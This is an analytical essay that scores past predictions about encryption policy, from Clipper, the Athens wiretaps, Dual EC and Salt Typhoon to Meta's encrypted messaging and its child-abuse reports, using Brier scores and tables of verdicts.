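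Prevention could reduce abuse even while reports fall, but Meta has not given a number that would show this. Davis had no figure when asked how many determined offenders had got around the new protections. Meta had criticised the CyberTipline count as an inaccurate measure of harm without offering a better one. Its narrower prediction was that it would still report more than its peers. This was an easy prediction, since Meta had been sending 85% of all reports, and it came true in 2024, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were the three largest sources.

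Privacy groups have mostly defended the right to encrypt rather than disputing the drop in reports. In the Nevada case, the ACLU (2024) filed a brief citing a 2015 article by three former national security officials, including a former NSA director, who thought the fear of widespread encryption was overblown. In New Mexico, the attorney general used Messenger's encryption as evidence against Meta. *New Mexico's Meta Ruling and Encryption* (Schneier, 2026) includes a critique of this as a worrying example of courts holding companies liable for design choices. Companies might avoid encryption to protect themselves from lawsuits, which would hurt users who need it.

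In July 2026 the Nevada judge barred Meta from making false or incomplete statements to minors in the state about the safety of encrypted messaging. She had found that the company had probably misled the public by leaving out risks its own staff had described. But she refused to order Meta to switch off encryption for those minors, because banning encryption would not remedy a misleading statement.

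The New Mexico judge reached a similar result in August. He found that most of the danger came from Facebook and Instagram recommending adults and children to each other. In a 2020 internal chat, a Meta employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of improper connections between adults and minors. The judge left encryption in place on Facebook and WhatsApp, partly because of its benefits to other users.

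He did order Meta to keep end-to-end encryption off Instagram for five years. Meta had already removed it there in May 2026, so the order mainly stops the company from bringing it back. The removal is unlikely to restore many reports, because Instagram's encryption had been optional, as MLex noted during the trial, and Meta could already scan the chats of everyone who had not turned it on. The removal also means the National Crime Agency's forecast of an 85% loss on Instagram cannot be tested.

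## Whether government access created security holes

Cryptographers predicted that any system built to let officials read private communications would also let in thieves and spies. Nobody can test that forecast at full scale, because the large escrow systems they warned about were never built. But the United States tried a small escrow system, many countries made phone companies build wiretapping into their networks, and the NSA may have hidden a weakness in a public standard. The important questions in each case are whether attackers used the access meant for officials and whether they could have done the same damage without it.

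### Clipper's access field

Every Clipper chip had its own permanent key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, one held by NIST, the American standards agency, and the other by an office of the Treasury Department. For each call, the two phones agreed on a separate 80-bit key. As Blaze describes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the chips then had to exchange a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field before they could communicate. The field contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key encrypted with the chip's permanent key. The chip encrypted the whole field with a second key that all Clipper chips shared.

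Police with a court order would have listened to a call in four steps:

1. They record the encrypted call and its access field.
2. They decrypt the field with the shared key and read the serial number.
3. They send the serial number to the two agencies, and each agency supplies its half of the chip's permanent key.
4. They join the halves, decrypt the call's key, and use that to decrypt the conversation.

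The chip would not decrypt a call without a valid access field, so users could not leave the field out. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, found that the chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. He could try random fields until the chip accepted one, which took an average of about 42 minutes on the hardware he tested. The accepted field contained nothing that police could use. Few people would wait 42 minutes to start a phone call, but a criminal could do so for e-mail or stored files.

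Denning, who had helped review Clipper for the government, told The New York Times (1994) that she didn't think the flaw undermined it. NIST (1994) replied that the system still gave users secure communications and let police carry out lawful wiretaps. NIST was right about the users, but its claim about wiretaps was weaker because a determined criminal could now use the NSA's cipher without the escrow. Outside experts had already checked the cipher and found it sound. The mistake was in the access mechanism, which Abelson and colleagues later argued was the hard part to build.

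As Monteiro notes, nobody ever found a flaw in Clipper that exposed users' calls. But the government abandoned the plan, and so few people used the chip that thieves had little reason to look for one. We therefore can't judge the forecast that escrowed keys would leak or Denning's forecast that the risk would be negligible.

### The Athens wiretaps

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders began tapping about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network. Their targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and other records.

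Vodafone's Ericsson telephone exchanges contained software that could copy a call to a second line for the police. Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the code without the program that operators use to enter and audit wiretaps. The intruders altered 29 of the exchange software's roughly 1,760 modules so that they could start wiretaps directly, and the exchanges sent a copy of each tapped conversation to mobile phones the intruders had registered. Their program kept its own hidden list of targets and concealed itself from the commands technicians used to check the software.

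The intruders accidentally exposed themselves in January 2005, when they updated their program and some text messages stopped getting through. Ericsson investigated and found the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of unauthorised code. Vodafone's chief executive had technicians remove it at once, which probably warned the intruders before police could trace their phones. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the American embassy, but no court appears to have established who was responsible.

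This case closely matches the prediction, because intruders took a function built for the police and used it to spy on the government. They were skilled and might have found another way to copy calls, but the upgrade had given them the tool they needed. They also had no encryption to break inside Vodafone's network, because Vodafone encrypted calls only between the handset and the nearest base station. Prevelakis and Spinellis note that encrypting calls from end to end would have made legal wiretaps very difficult too. Vodafone had the wiretapping code without the controls meant to go with it, as supporters of access can point out, but the cryptographers had predicted that access systems would be badly run as well as badly designed.

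### A suspect random-number generator

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had developed. It uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rule for adding points together. Multiplying a point by a whole number $s$ means adding together $s$ copies of it. This is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to work out $s$ from the original point and the result.

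The generator holds a secret number $s$. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point $sQ$, then replaces $s$ with the horizontal coordinate of $sP$. Suppose that an eavesdropper knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. Then:

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

The output leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate of $sQ$. The eavesdropper tries all 65,536 possibilities and multiplies each resulting point by $d$ to get a candidate for the generator's next secret number. By checking the candidates against a little more output, the eavesdropper finds the right one and can predict every later number the generator produces. Whoever chose $P$ and $Q$ could easily have known $d$, but nobody else could feasibly find it.

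Two Microsoft researchers pointed out a weakness in Dual EC in 2007. After the Snowden disclosures of 2013, NIST advised against using Dual EC and later withdrew it. Monteiro reports that commentators suspected the NSA of planting the weakness, which the agency has not acknowledged.

In December 2015 the American network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. The software used Dual EC with a $Q$ that Juniper had supplied. Juniper believed this was safe because a second generator processed the output, but researchers found that a programming error had kept the second generator from running. In 2012 someone had replaced Juniper's $Q$ in the code with a different value. If the intruders knew the matching $d$, they could record and decrypt traffic from private networks that used the firewalls.

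Juniper distributed the altered code for more than three years, exposing its customers. Nobody has published an account of what the intruders read, and if they recorded traffic elsewhere on the network, that would leave no trace on the firewall. Bloomberg News reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had pressed Juniper to include Dual EC and that investigators linked the changes to Chinese state hackers.

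If the NSA did plant the weakness, Juniper is a clear example of one country's backdoor becoming another's. But unlike the systems that officials had proposed in public, Dual EC had no court orders, split keys or records of use. The intruders could also already change Juniper's code, so they could have planted a different weakness. A later change did let anyone who knew a certain password take control of a firewall. Dual EC mainly helped the intruders by making the first change hard to notice, because they only had to replace one long number with another.

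### Salt Typhoon

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies. They had stolen customers' call records, the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that at least nine companies were compromised, including Verizon and AT&T. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, also targeted Donald Trump's phone while he was running for president.

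The information about court orders connects this case to the prediction. China could use a list of the phone numbers under surveillance to learn which of its agents the FBI had identified. This harm comes directly from a system built for lawful access.

The rest of the damage fits the prediction less well. Even without a wiretapping law, phone companies would keep call records for billing and be able to listen to ordinary calls. The official statement did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretapping systems. Cisco, which made some of the equipment that was broken into, said in 2025 that the hackers had mostly used stolen passwords. SecurityWeek reported that officials thought the hackers wanted broad access to the phone system, beyond the surveillance data. Removing every wiretapping function would have protected the surveillance list but probably not most of the call records.

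Gallagher reports that a study for CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the attack. That seems optimistic, since even the attack did not produce lasting rules. The communications regulator adopted safeguards and then rolled them back, and the replacement that senators have proposed is voluntary (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

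The attack changed the government's public advice. On a call in December 2024, Jeff Greene, a senior CISA official, told Americans that "encryption is your friend", The Intercept (2024) reported. The same article described the FBI's long history of complaints about encryption, but NBC Washington reported that an FBI official on the call also recommended encrypted messaging apps. Two weeks later, CISA published its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) for senior officials and politicians at particular risk. Its first recommendation, as the law firm Cooley (2025) notes, was to "use only end-to-end encrypted communications", and it suggested apps such as Signal.

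The FBI still held its position. Its official spoke of "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that still lets a company answer a warrant, which Signal's does not. The advice therefore reflects a split within the government over how to weigh the risk of foreign spying against investigators' needs.

### Systems without a known breach

Phone networks have had wiretapping systems for decades, with few known cases of outsiders abusing them. American courts alone have authorised more than 64,000 wiretaps since 2000. If access systems always led to disaster, there should be more cases like Athens. However, the Washington Post reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers who broke into Google had reached a database of surveillance orders, which resembles part of the Salt Typhoon case.

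The known cases are surely an undercount, because spies try to stay hidden and companies have little reason to publicise failures. The Athens taps ran for about seven months, and might have run much longer without the faulty update. Phone networks are also an imperfect test of key escrow, because they let police hear calls that the company can already hear, whereas escrow would create a new store of keys to data that companies otherwise could not read.

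Cloud storage is a closer comparison. Apple holds the keys to most customers' iCloud backups and uses them to answer court orders, and nobody is known to have stolen those keys. But in 2011 hackers stole information about the security company RSA's login tokens and used it to attack the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the e-mail of the US commerce secretary and others. An official review blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft. A well-run key store can evidently go many years without a known theft, but even large technology companies don't always run them well.

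### Designs for safer access

Since about 2014 some cryptographers have tried to design access that would be hard to abuse. Monteiro calls their proposals "lawful-surveillance protocols". The two most discussed, by the computer scientist Stefan Savage and the former Microsoft executive Ray Ozzie, would store an encrypted copy of the passcode on the phone. Police would need both the phone and the manufacturer's help, so someone who stole the manufacturer's keys could not read phones remotely.

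| Design | How police would get in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's self-escrow | They hold the phone for a set period and get the manufacturer's authorisation, and the phone notifies its owner | Insiders or hackers could steal the manufacturer's keys |
| Ozzie's CLEAR | They get the passcode with the manufacturer's help, with no waiting period | A fake phone could trick police into unlocking someone else's |
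| Judge, jury and encryptioner | Several institutions approve, then police find randomly chosen people whose devices must also approve | Police could secretly coerce the institutions and silence the people |
| Crumple zones | They spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, plus $1,000 to $1 million for each message | Any attacker rich enough could get in, with or without legal authority |
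| ARLEAS | A judge authorises access, and the message opens only after a public log records it | A judge and police could act together in bad faith |

Ozzie's design had a subtle weakness. A locked phone would display a code for police to send to the manufacturer, which would reply with an unlocking code for police to type into the phone. The cryptographer Eran Tromer pointed out that a criminal could steal a victim's phone, make a fake phone that displays the same code and let police seize the fake. Police would get the victim's unlocking code and type it into the fake, which would send it to the criminal.

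Savage compared the manufacturer's unlocking keys to the keys companies already use to sign software updates. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, replied that companies use signing keys perhaps once a month, while police would need unlocking keys every day, so more staff would handle them. He added that a stolen unlocking key would open a seized phone immediately, whereas a thief with a signing key would still have to build an attack. Savage answered that companies could require several employees to approve each use. Another researcher, Mayank Varia, suggested handling police requests only when the company issues updates.

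Varia's idea would answer much of Green's objection, but police would have to wait weeks. The batches would also be large, since the 44 agencies in Upturn's study alone copied data from about 10,000 phones a year. Monteiro reports that researchers on both sides, including Savage, agree that no existing design is ready for billions of phones. Safe access to encrypted messages is harder still, because police usually want to intercept them remotely and good messaging apps discard their keys. The cryptographers' claim that nobody knows how to build safe access at scale has therefore held up since 1997, though this doesn't prove that it is impossible.

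### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's technical capability notice to Apple is the closest any democracy has come to imposing access on a mass-market encrypted product. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, but does not itself authorise surveillance. The obligation can include removing encryption the company has applied. The company may not reveal the notice without the government's permission.

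The first order reportedly covered users worldwide. In February 2025, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for cloud data, from Britain instead of publicly offering a new way into it. Users there who had not already turned it on still cannot. The government told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police.

The order reduced security because British users lost protection they could otherwise have chosen. Nobody is known to have stolen their data as a result, so the forecast about thieves and spies remains untested here. The cryptographers' warning that such demands would cross borders matches events better. American officials objected to an order that reached their own citizens, and Monteiro cites press reports that a second order applied only to British citizens' data.

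In November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) recorded that it had dismissed Apple's first claim after a change of circumstances and that Apple had brought a second in July. Four other claimants, including Privacy International and Liberty, have a separate case. The tribunal had planned a full hearing for December, but the parties agreed that this was impractical and now expect one in the first half of 2027, partly in private. British courts must take account of rulings by the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), that court found it disproportionate for Russia to require messaging services to keep the ability to decrypt messages, because this would weaken security for every user.

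### Apple's abandoned scanning plan

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to compare photos with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple would learn about matches only after an account had about 30 of them. Apple's servers and then a human reviewer would check the matches for mistakes before Apple reported anyone.

Apple argued that this was more private than scanning everything on its servers, and published favourable assessments by three academic experts. But within 48 hours of the fingerprinting code being published, researchers had made harmless pictures that matched other images' fingerprints. They had also made small changes to images that altered their fingerprints, which could let abuse material escape detection. Apple replied that its later checks would catch false matches, which answered the first problem but did not address altered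 images that escaped detection.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, when it announced Advanced Data Protection. It later agreed with its critics that scanning everyone's private data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to demands to search for other content.

### When security is not the whole objection

Monteiro cites the opposition to Apple's plan as evidence that security concerns alone cannot explain why critics reject exceptional access. *Bugs in our Pockets* listed many technical dangers but did not claim that Apple's system would be less secure than scanning on servers. Its most fundamental objection was to searching everyone's devices without suspicion, and that objection would apply even if the scanner worked perfectly.

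Monteiro makes a similar argument about police hacking. Several leading critics of exceptional access accept hacking as a better alternative, although hacking tools can also be stolen. In 2017 someone took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, and a year later extortionists claimed to have code belonging to Grayshift. Monteiro imagines a law that required phones to store their own escrowed passcodes but banned police from buying hacking tools. Such a law might make phones safer overall by shrinking the market that rewards people for keeping flaws secret, but most critics would presumably still oppose it.

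Critics could answer that nobody can calculate whether the law would make phones safer, and that the escrow would be in every phone, while a hacking tool works only until the manufacturer fixes the flaw it exploits. Monteiro accepts that the balance might be negative, but argues that privacy should not depend entirely on that calculation. If a government can open everyone's phone, it gains power over all of them, however carefully it guards the key.

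The argument does not make the cryptographers' forecasts less accurate, since a person can oppose access on principle and still be right about its dangers. It does help explain why their public case relied so heavily on security. Monteiro notes that officials already treat security as a priority, so a case based on security appeals to a concern they already have. The argument also means that a safe design, if anyone produced one, would answer the technical forecast but would not settle whether governments should have access.

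## The scores, and the errors each side repeated

Most predictions in the encryption dispute can't be scored until someone adds a date or a threshold. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May predicted that the technology would become "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable" within ten years. But he gave no date for his prediction that encryption would "alter completely" governments' ability to tax. One test is tax revenue as a share of national income, which averaged a record 34.1% across OECD member countries in 2024 (OECD, 2025). May was partly right, since most democracies failed to stop encryption.

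Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, did give a rough date for his prediction. In January 2018 he said that the problem of locked phones was "going to be a lot worse in just a couple of years" without a responsible solution, according to WLRN's *FBI Over-Counted Encrypted Phones Connected To Crimes* (2018). Congress passed no such solution, so his condition was met. But the FBI withdrew its count of locked phones that May because of a counting error and does not appear to have published a corrected one, so nobody can score the forecast. Wray may well have been right, because the share of wiretaps that police could not read nearly quadrupled between 2017 and 2019.

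The table covers every camp and favours predictions that were famous or unusually exact. A different selection would give different totals, so the number of good and bad verdicts does not measure any camp's accuracy.

| Who | When | Checkable reading | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, cypherpunk | 1988 | Nobody can stop encryption after ten years, and states lose much of their tax | Democracies did not stop it, but the tax share is at a record | Partly right |
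| CPSR, civil libertarians | 1994 | If the government adopts Clipper, rival standards die out | Rivals outlasted Clipper | Wrong |
| Denning, supporter of escrow | 1994 | Within ten years of default encryption, police cannot read a quarter of wiretaps, or solve far fewer murders | 28% of wiretaps unreadable in 2025, but no sign of a lasting fall in solved murders | Partly right |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, industry | 1995 | Export controls cost up to $60 billion in sales in 2000 | Government relaxed the controls that January | Cannot be scored |
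| Abelson and colleagues, cryptographers | 1997 | A worldwide key recovery system releases keys to the wrong people | Nobody built one | Cannot be scored |
| Abelson and colleagues | 1997 | Without controls, many applications soon include strong encryption | Took about 15 years after the controls ended | Right but much later than implied |
| Freeh, FBI | 1997 | Police "soon" cannot read a tenth of wiretaps | Happened in 2019 | Right but much later than implied |
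| Freeh | 1997 | Encryption devastates the ability to solve crime by 2025 | Police solved about two-thirds of murders in 2025 | Wrong |
| Denning and Baugh, survey of police | 1997 | Many criminals soon use whatever encryption comes with the product | Happened with phones from 2014 and messages from 2016 | Right but much later than implied |
| Nelson, former Clinton official | 1998 | Encryption covers all communications by 2015 | About 45% of mobile traffic in 2015 | Wrong |
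| Abelson and colleagues | 2015 | Access built for police lets in intruders | No mandate for phones or apps, but hackers took court-order data from phone companies | Partly right |
| Berkman Center's *Don't Panic* panel | 2016 | Most companies do not adopt end-to-end encryption | Big messaging apps did, but email and most cloud storage did not | Partly right |
| Wray, FBI | 2018 | Number of locked phones at least doubles by 2020 | No reliable count | Cannot be scored |
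| NCMEC, child protection | 2019 | More than half of abuse reports vanish if companies encrypt | 19% fewer incidents in 2024, with Instagram's chats mostly unencrypted | Partly right |
| Meta staff, industry | 2023 | Encrypting Messenger loses 7.5 million reports a year | Meta's incidents fell by 6.9 million in 2024 | Right |

Meta's staff made the only forecast that was right without qualification. They had good data, looked only a short way ahead, and were writing for colleagues rather than legislators. Most of the other forecasters lacked at least two of those advantages.

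### One sentence, three scores

Freeh's best-known prediction shows how much a verdict depends on the scorer. He told the Senate that widespread encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate" the fight against crime and terrorism. He gave no probability, but "will" sounds confident, so we can assume he meant 90%. The table gives his Brier score on each reading (lower is better).

| Reading of Freeh's sentence | Did it happen? | Brier score |
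|---|---|---|
| Police cannot read a tenth of wiretaps by 2007 | No | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Police cannot read a tenth of wiretaps by 2025 | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Encryption has devastated the ability to solve crime by 2025 | No, on the evidence of solved murders | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Freeh scores much worse than that on two readings and almost perfectly on the third.

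The first two readings differ only in the deadline. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping* calls encryption "effectively a non-issue" as late as 2010, but the unread share passed 10% in 2019. Moving the deadline from 2018 to 2019 therefore changes Freeh's score from 0.81 to 0.01.

His assumed confidence matters less, because any probability above 50% puts the two scores on opposite sides of 0.25. At 60% they would be closer together, at 0.36 and 0.16.

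Averaging the readings doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which readings the scorer includes. The three scores average 0.54, which is poor. A sympathetic scorer could add the wiretap reading for 2022 and 2024, which came true in both years, and the average would improve to 0.33 even though Freeh had made no further predictions.

The 2007 reading should stay, although Freeh's defenders could fairly object that strong encryption had not yet spread, so the condition in one of his sentences had not been met. He also told the senators, "This is not a problem that will begin sometime in the future", and asked them to act at once. They would have been surprised that the courts reported no unreadable wiretap for another 15 years.

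The last reading matters most for public safety, but it is the least certain because nobody knows how many crimes police would have solved without strong encryption. A judge who is only 80% sure that the prediction failed could weight the two possible scores by their probabilities, which gives 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65, still far worse than a coin toss.

### What officials got wrong

Officials drew steep trends from a handful of cases. If the number of FBI intercepts frustrated by encryption had kept doubling from the 12 that Freeh counted for 1996, it would have reached 192 in 2000, but the courts counted none that year. The two counts may not cover the same wiretaps, since Freeh's could include intelligence cases, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In February 2000, Freeh cited 53 cases involving encryption and said that if nothing changed "we will be unable to investigate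 some of the major cases" of cybercrime, according to The Register. Investigators have since solved many such cases, some by breaking into the criminals' own servers.

They also underrated workarounds. In July 1997 Freeh called key recovery "the only viable way" to get "timely" decryption of lawfully seized data. Denning and Baugh's survey that year found otherwise. An executive at a data recovery company had told them that 90% of the systems it broke failed somewhere other than in the encryption itself. Freeh could have answered that breaking in often took months, which was not timely. His forecast about wiretaps did come true once workarounds for live messages became scarce, but that took roughly 20 years longer than he had allowed for.

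Officials often published bad counts, and some of them knew it. In September 2015 Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). A Justice Department lawyer at the same event agreed that officials had to give a sense of the scale. Two years later the FBI gave a figure that was too high by a factor of four to eight. Wray said that each of nearly 7,800 locked devices was "tied to a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim, a specific threat", according to ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones*. If the FBI's later internal estimate of about 1,200 was right, more than 6,000 of the devices he described this way were counting errors.

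The most damaging error was to assume that losing an investigative tool meant losing safety. Freeh, who has two rows in the table, was eventually right about the wiretaps but wrong about the crime. NCMEC was more careful, since it forecast a fall in reports and warns that reports do not measure abuse. Others in the Messenger dispute have conflated reports with abuse. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that state officials called many of the company's tips "trash", and that Meta's head of child safety policy blamed federal law for the excess.

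Sometimes investigators keep even the tool they were expected to lose. In April 2026 companies in the EU again lost permission to scan private messages, as they had before the earlier 58% fall in reports. Yet *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that in June Germany's federal police were still receiving more than 10,000 tips a month, as many as before. Some companies may have kept scanning without permission. A forecaster who expected the earlier fall to repeat would have been wrong about Germany, at least in the first months.

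### What cryptographers and civil libertarians got wrong

The cryptographers had strong arguments that large access systems would sometimes fail. In public, they tended to conclude from this that failure would be disastrous, which does not follow, as the short list of known breaches in phone wiretapping systems suggests. Abelson and colleagues were right that access systems add risk, but they never estimated how much. Their main forecast is therefore hard to refute, and would have been even if some government had built key escrow and lost a few keys.

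The civil libertarians who wrote to Clinton in 1994 said that four harms "will" happen, but all four depended on Clipper's success. Their passing suspicion that the plan would not be truly voluntary was more accurate. FBI documents released later show that the bureau believed the government would have to mandate this kind of encryption, according to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*. In September 1997, law enforcement officials told a Senate panel that every encryption product sold in the country should have a way in for police, "like an airbag in a car" (McCullagh 1997, *FBI calls for mandatory key escrow*). Congress never passed such a law, so the signatories were right about the FBI's intentions but overestimated its power.

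Later critics repeated Freeh's mistake of inferring a trend from a few cases, but in the opposite direction. When the courts published their wiretap figures for 2015, The Intercept stressed that state wiretaps had risen by 21% while those that encountered encryption had fallen from 22 to 7. That drop is about as weak a basis for a trend as Freeh's rise from 5 to 12. Both sides drew their conclusions just before the numbers moved the other way.

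The critics also said little about the harm strong encryption would do. The 1994 letter lists the dangers of Clipper but no dangers of going without it. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues explicitly left it to supporters of key recovery to prove its benefits. That is a reasonable way to divide the work in a debate, but some of the harms later became countable. There were 486 unreadable wiretaps in 2025, and Meta reported 6.9 million fewer incidents in a year. A critic who had said in 1997 that police would lose many wiretaps, but that the security was worth it, would now have a better record than one who denied there was a problem.

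### What industry got wrong

The industry's loss estimates came from companies that wanted the export controls gone. In a newspaper brief that DRG reposted, a technology director at one of the sponsors of the $60 billion study called it the first attempt to show "the real economic impact" of the export laws.

An independent comparison makes the figure look high. *Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000) cites a 1995 study that put the sales lost to all American export controls, on everything from machine tools to computers, at $10 billion to $40 billion. The industry's upper estimate for encryption alone in 2000 was $60 billion. Elwell, an economist who worked for Congress, also estimated that the country loses only 5% to 35% of the value of lost exports, because the workers and capital go on to produce something else. On that basis, even $60 billion in lost sales would have cost the country $3 billion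 to $21 billion. He thought the groups affected by export controls might be overstating the damage.

Research on other subjects finds the same tendency. In 2002 the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and actual costs were on average 28% above the estimates. Honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, so they concluded that promoters had understated costs to win approval. The software companies had the opposite incentive, since a high estimate helped their case.

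Forecasters without a financial stake could still have an interest in the outcome. The Economic Strategy Institute was outside the industry, but it urged an immediate end to the controls and estimated losses of up to $96 billion over five years, or $140 billion if the government also imposed key escrow. In a news item reposted in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998), McCullagh's colleague Jonathan Gregg compared this with an estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs and had no side in the dispute. The office thought escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year. The institute's extra $44 billion for escrow works out to almost $9 billion a year, more than four times the office's highest figure. The two may have counted different costs, and nobody can say which was closer, because the government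 never imposed escrow.

Some industry forecasts were never tested because the industry got the policy change it wanted. In May 1999 the trade association CCIA (1999) warned that the controls were helping foreign competitors and "moving jobs and product development offshore". Four months later the administration announced that it would relax the controls.

Meta provides the clearest evidence that a forecast can change with its audience. Its staff privately estimated how many reports would be lost, while the company publicly promised to keep reporting more than its peers. Both forecasts came true, but only the private one gave the size of the loss to police.

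### What the cypherpunks got wrong

May expected that people would trade anonymously once encryption let them, and that governments would lose control as a result. His manifesto compares encryption to the printing press, which weakened the medieval guilds, and to barbed wire, which changed who controlled the American frontier.

He overlooked how governments collect tax on wages. Labour taxes drove the record tax revenue of 2024, according to the OECD, and in most rich countries employers deduct much of that tax from wages and report it to the government. Encryption can hide a message about a salary, but the employer still knows the salary and has to report it. To avoid the tax, both worker and employer would have to leave the legal economy, which few want to do.

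May was more perceptive about crime. He admitted that anonymous markets would make "assassinations and extortion" possible, and extortion has become one of the main criminal uses of encryption.

### Errors that every camp made

Nearly everyone got the timing wrong. Freeh, Nelson, Abelson and colleagues, and Denning and Baugh all expected encryption to spread long before it did. The critics of 2016 made the opposite mistake by assuming that a problem that had stayed small for 15 years would stay small. The National Research Council had explained in 1996 why both errors were likely. Some technologies are useful only when many other people have them, so their use grows slowly for years and then suddenly takes off. A straight-line projection from the past five or ten years misses the jump. The Council acknowledged that the timing of the jump would be hard to predict.

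Chance events affect the timing too. According to Security Affairs, James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said Snowden's disclosures had brought the spread of encryption forward by seven years. Clapper had a reason to blame Snowden, and Apple had started work on its encrypted phone five years before the leaks. But if Clapper was even roughly right, a forecaster in 1997 who understood the technology perfectly could still have missed the date by several years.

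Hardly any of the two camps' main public warnings included a date for the harm, which made the errors harder to see. Vague wording also made some warnings harder to prove wrong. Denning wrote that encryption "could" jeopardize public safety, while Freeh said that it "will" devastate crime-fighting. They feared much the same thing, yet Denning's sentence is rated "partly right" and one of Freeh's is rated "wrong". Denning's caution explains part of that difference, but "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

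In the studies that Lehner and colleagues cite, readers took "likely" to mean anything from 0.3 to 0.8. If the event happens, a forecaster who wrote "likely" scores 0.49 on the lowest interpretation and 0.04 on the highest. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.09 and 0.64. So the forecaster can beat a coin toss either way by choosing the interpretation afterwards. This needn't be dishonest, since people tend to remember having meant whatever fits the outcome.

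All the camps also missed harms outside the question before Congress, most clearly ransomware. May and Denning each mentioned extortion only briefly, in arguments about something else. Key escrow would not have stopped ransomware, so the threat helped neither side's case and neither pursued it. The same is true of the weak export ciphers that left websites open to attack in 2015. The industry had studied lost sales in detail because they were its argument against the rules.

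### Objections to scoring old predictions

The table has fifteen rows but far fewer than fifteen independent tests. Six of them depend largely on one fact, that companies switched on strong encryption by default only from 2014. If Apple had done so in 2004, the forecasts by Freeh, Denning and Baugh, and Abelson and colleagues would all have looked more accurate, and Nelson's might have too. Telling two fairly similar forecasters apart by their Brier scores can take hundreds of forecasts, so this record is too small to rank the camps.

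Researchers who study world politics face the same difficulty. *Long range subjective probability* notes plenty of anecdotes about spectacular failures of long-range forecasting, and aims only to find any topic on which such forecasts do well. The encryption record is closer to a collection of anecdotes than to that kind of study, but it can still show that particular mistakes recur. Freeh in 1997 and 2000 and the critics in 2016 all read too much into a few cases, though with different data and aims.

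Hindsight is a more serious problem, because the scorer knows the outcome before choosing the test. Freeh was right if the threshold is a tenth of wiretaps, which the unread share has passed, but wrong in every year so far if the threshold is half. Showing several readings side by side, as with Freeh's sentence, lets readers see the choice but does not remove it.

*Predicting The Past* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is for historians to predict what happened where evidence is missing and check themselves when documents turn up or are declassified. For example, the FBI may one day publish its corrected count of locked phones for 2017, so people who think the problem was exaggerated and people who don't can both estimate that count now and attach a probability to their estimate. They can do the same for secret intelligence cases that encryption blocked and for undisclosed thefts of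 keys by spies. A side that did well on such questions would show that it understands the past better than its opponents, since it would have made its predictions before knowing the answers.

Some warnings also changed what happened. The FBI's 1992 forecast that wiretaps would become unintelligible did not come true, perhaps because Congress listened and passed the 1994 wiretap law. Protests helped defeat Clipper, and the industry's estimates helped end the export controls. Such forecasts cannot be scored when the harm never came, because the warning may have prevented it or it might never have come anyway.

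This objection does not protect both sides equally. Congress never gave Freeh the access law he wanted, and strong encryption spread without key recovery. Those were the conditions he warned about, so his forecast can be tested. His opponents mostly won in the United States, and their gravest warnings were about conditions that never arose. The officials have more forecasts judged wrong or late partly because they lost the policy argument. If Congress had made key escrow compulsory in 1997, the cryptographers would now be the ones with a long record to check, and Freeh could say that the law had prevented the disaster.

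## How far the comparison with AI holds

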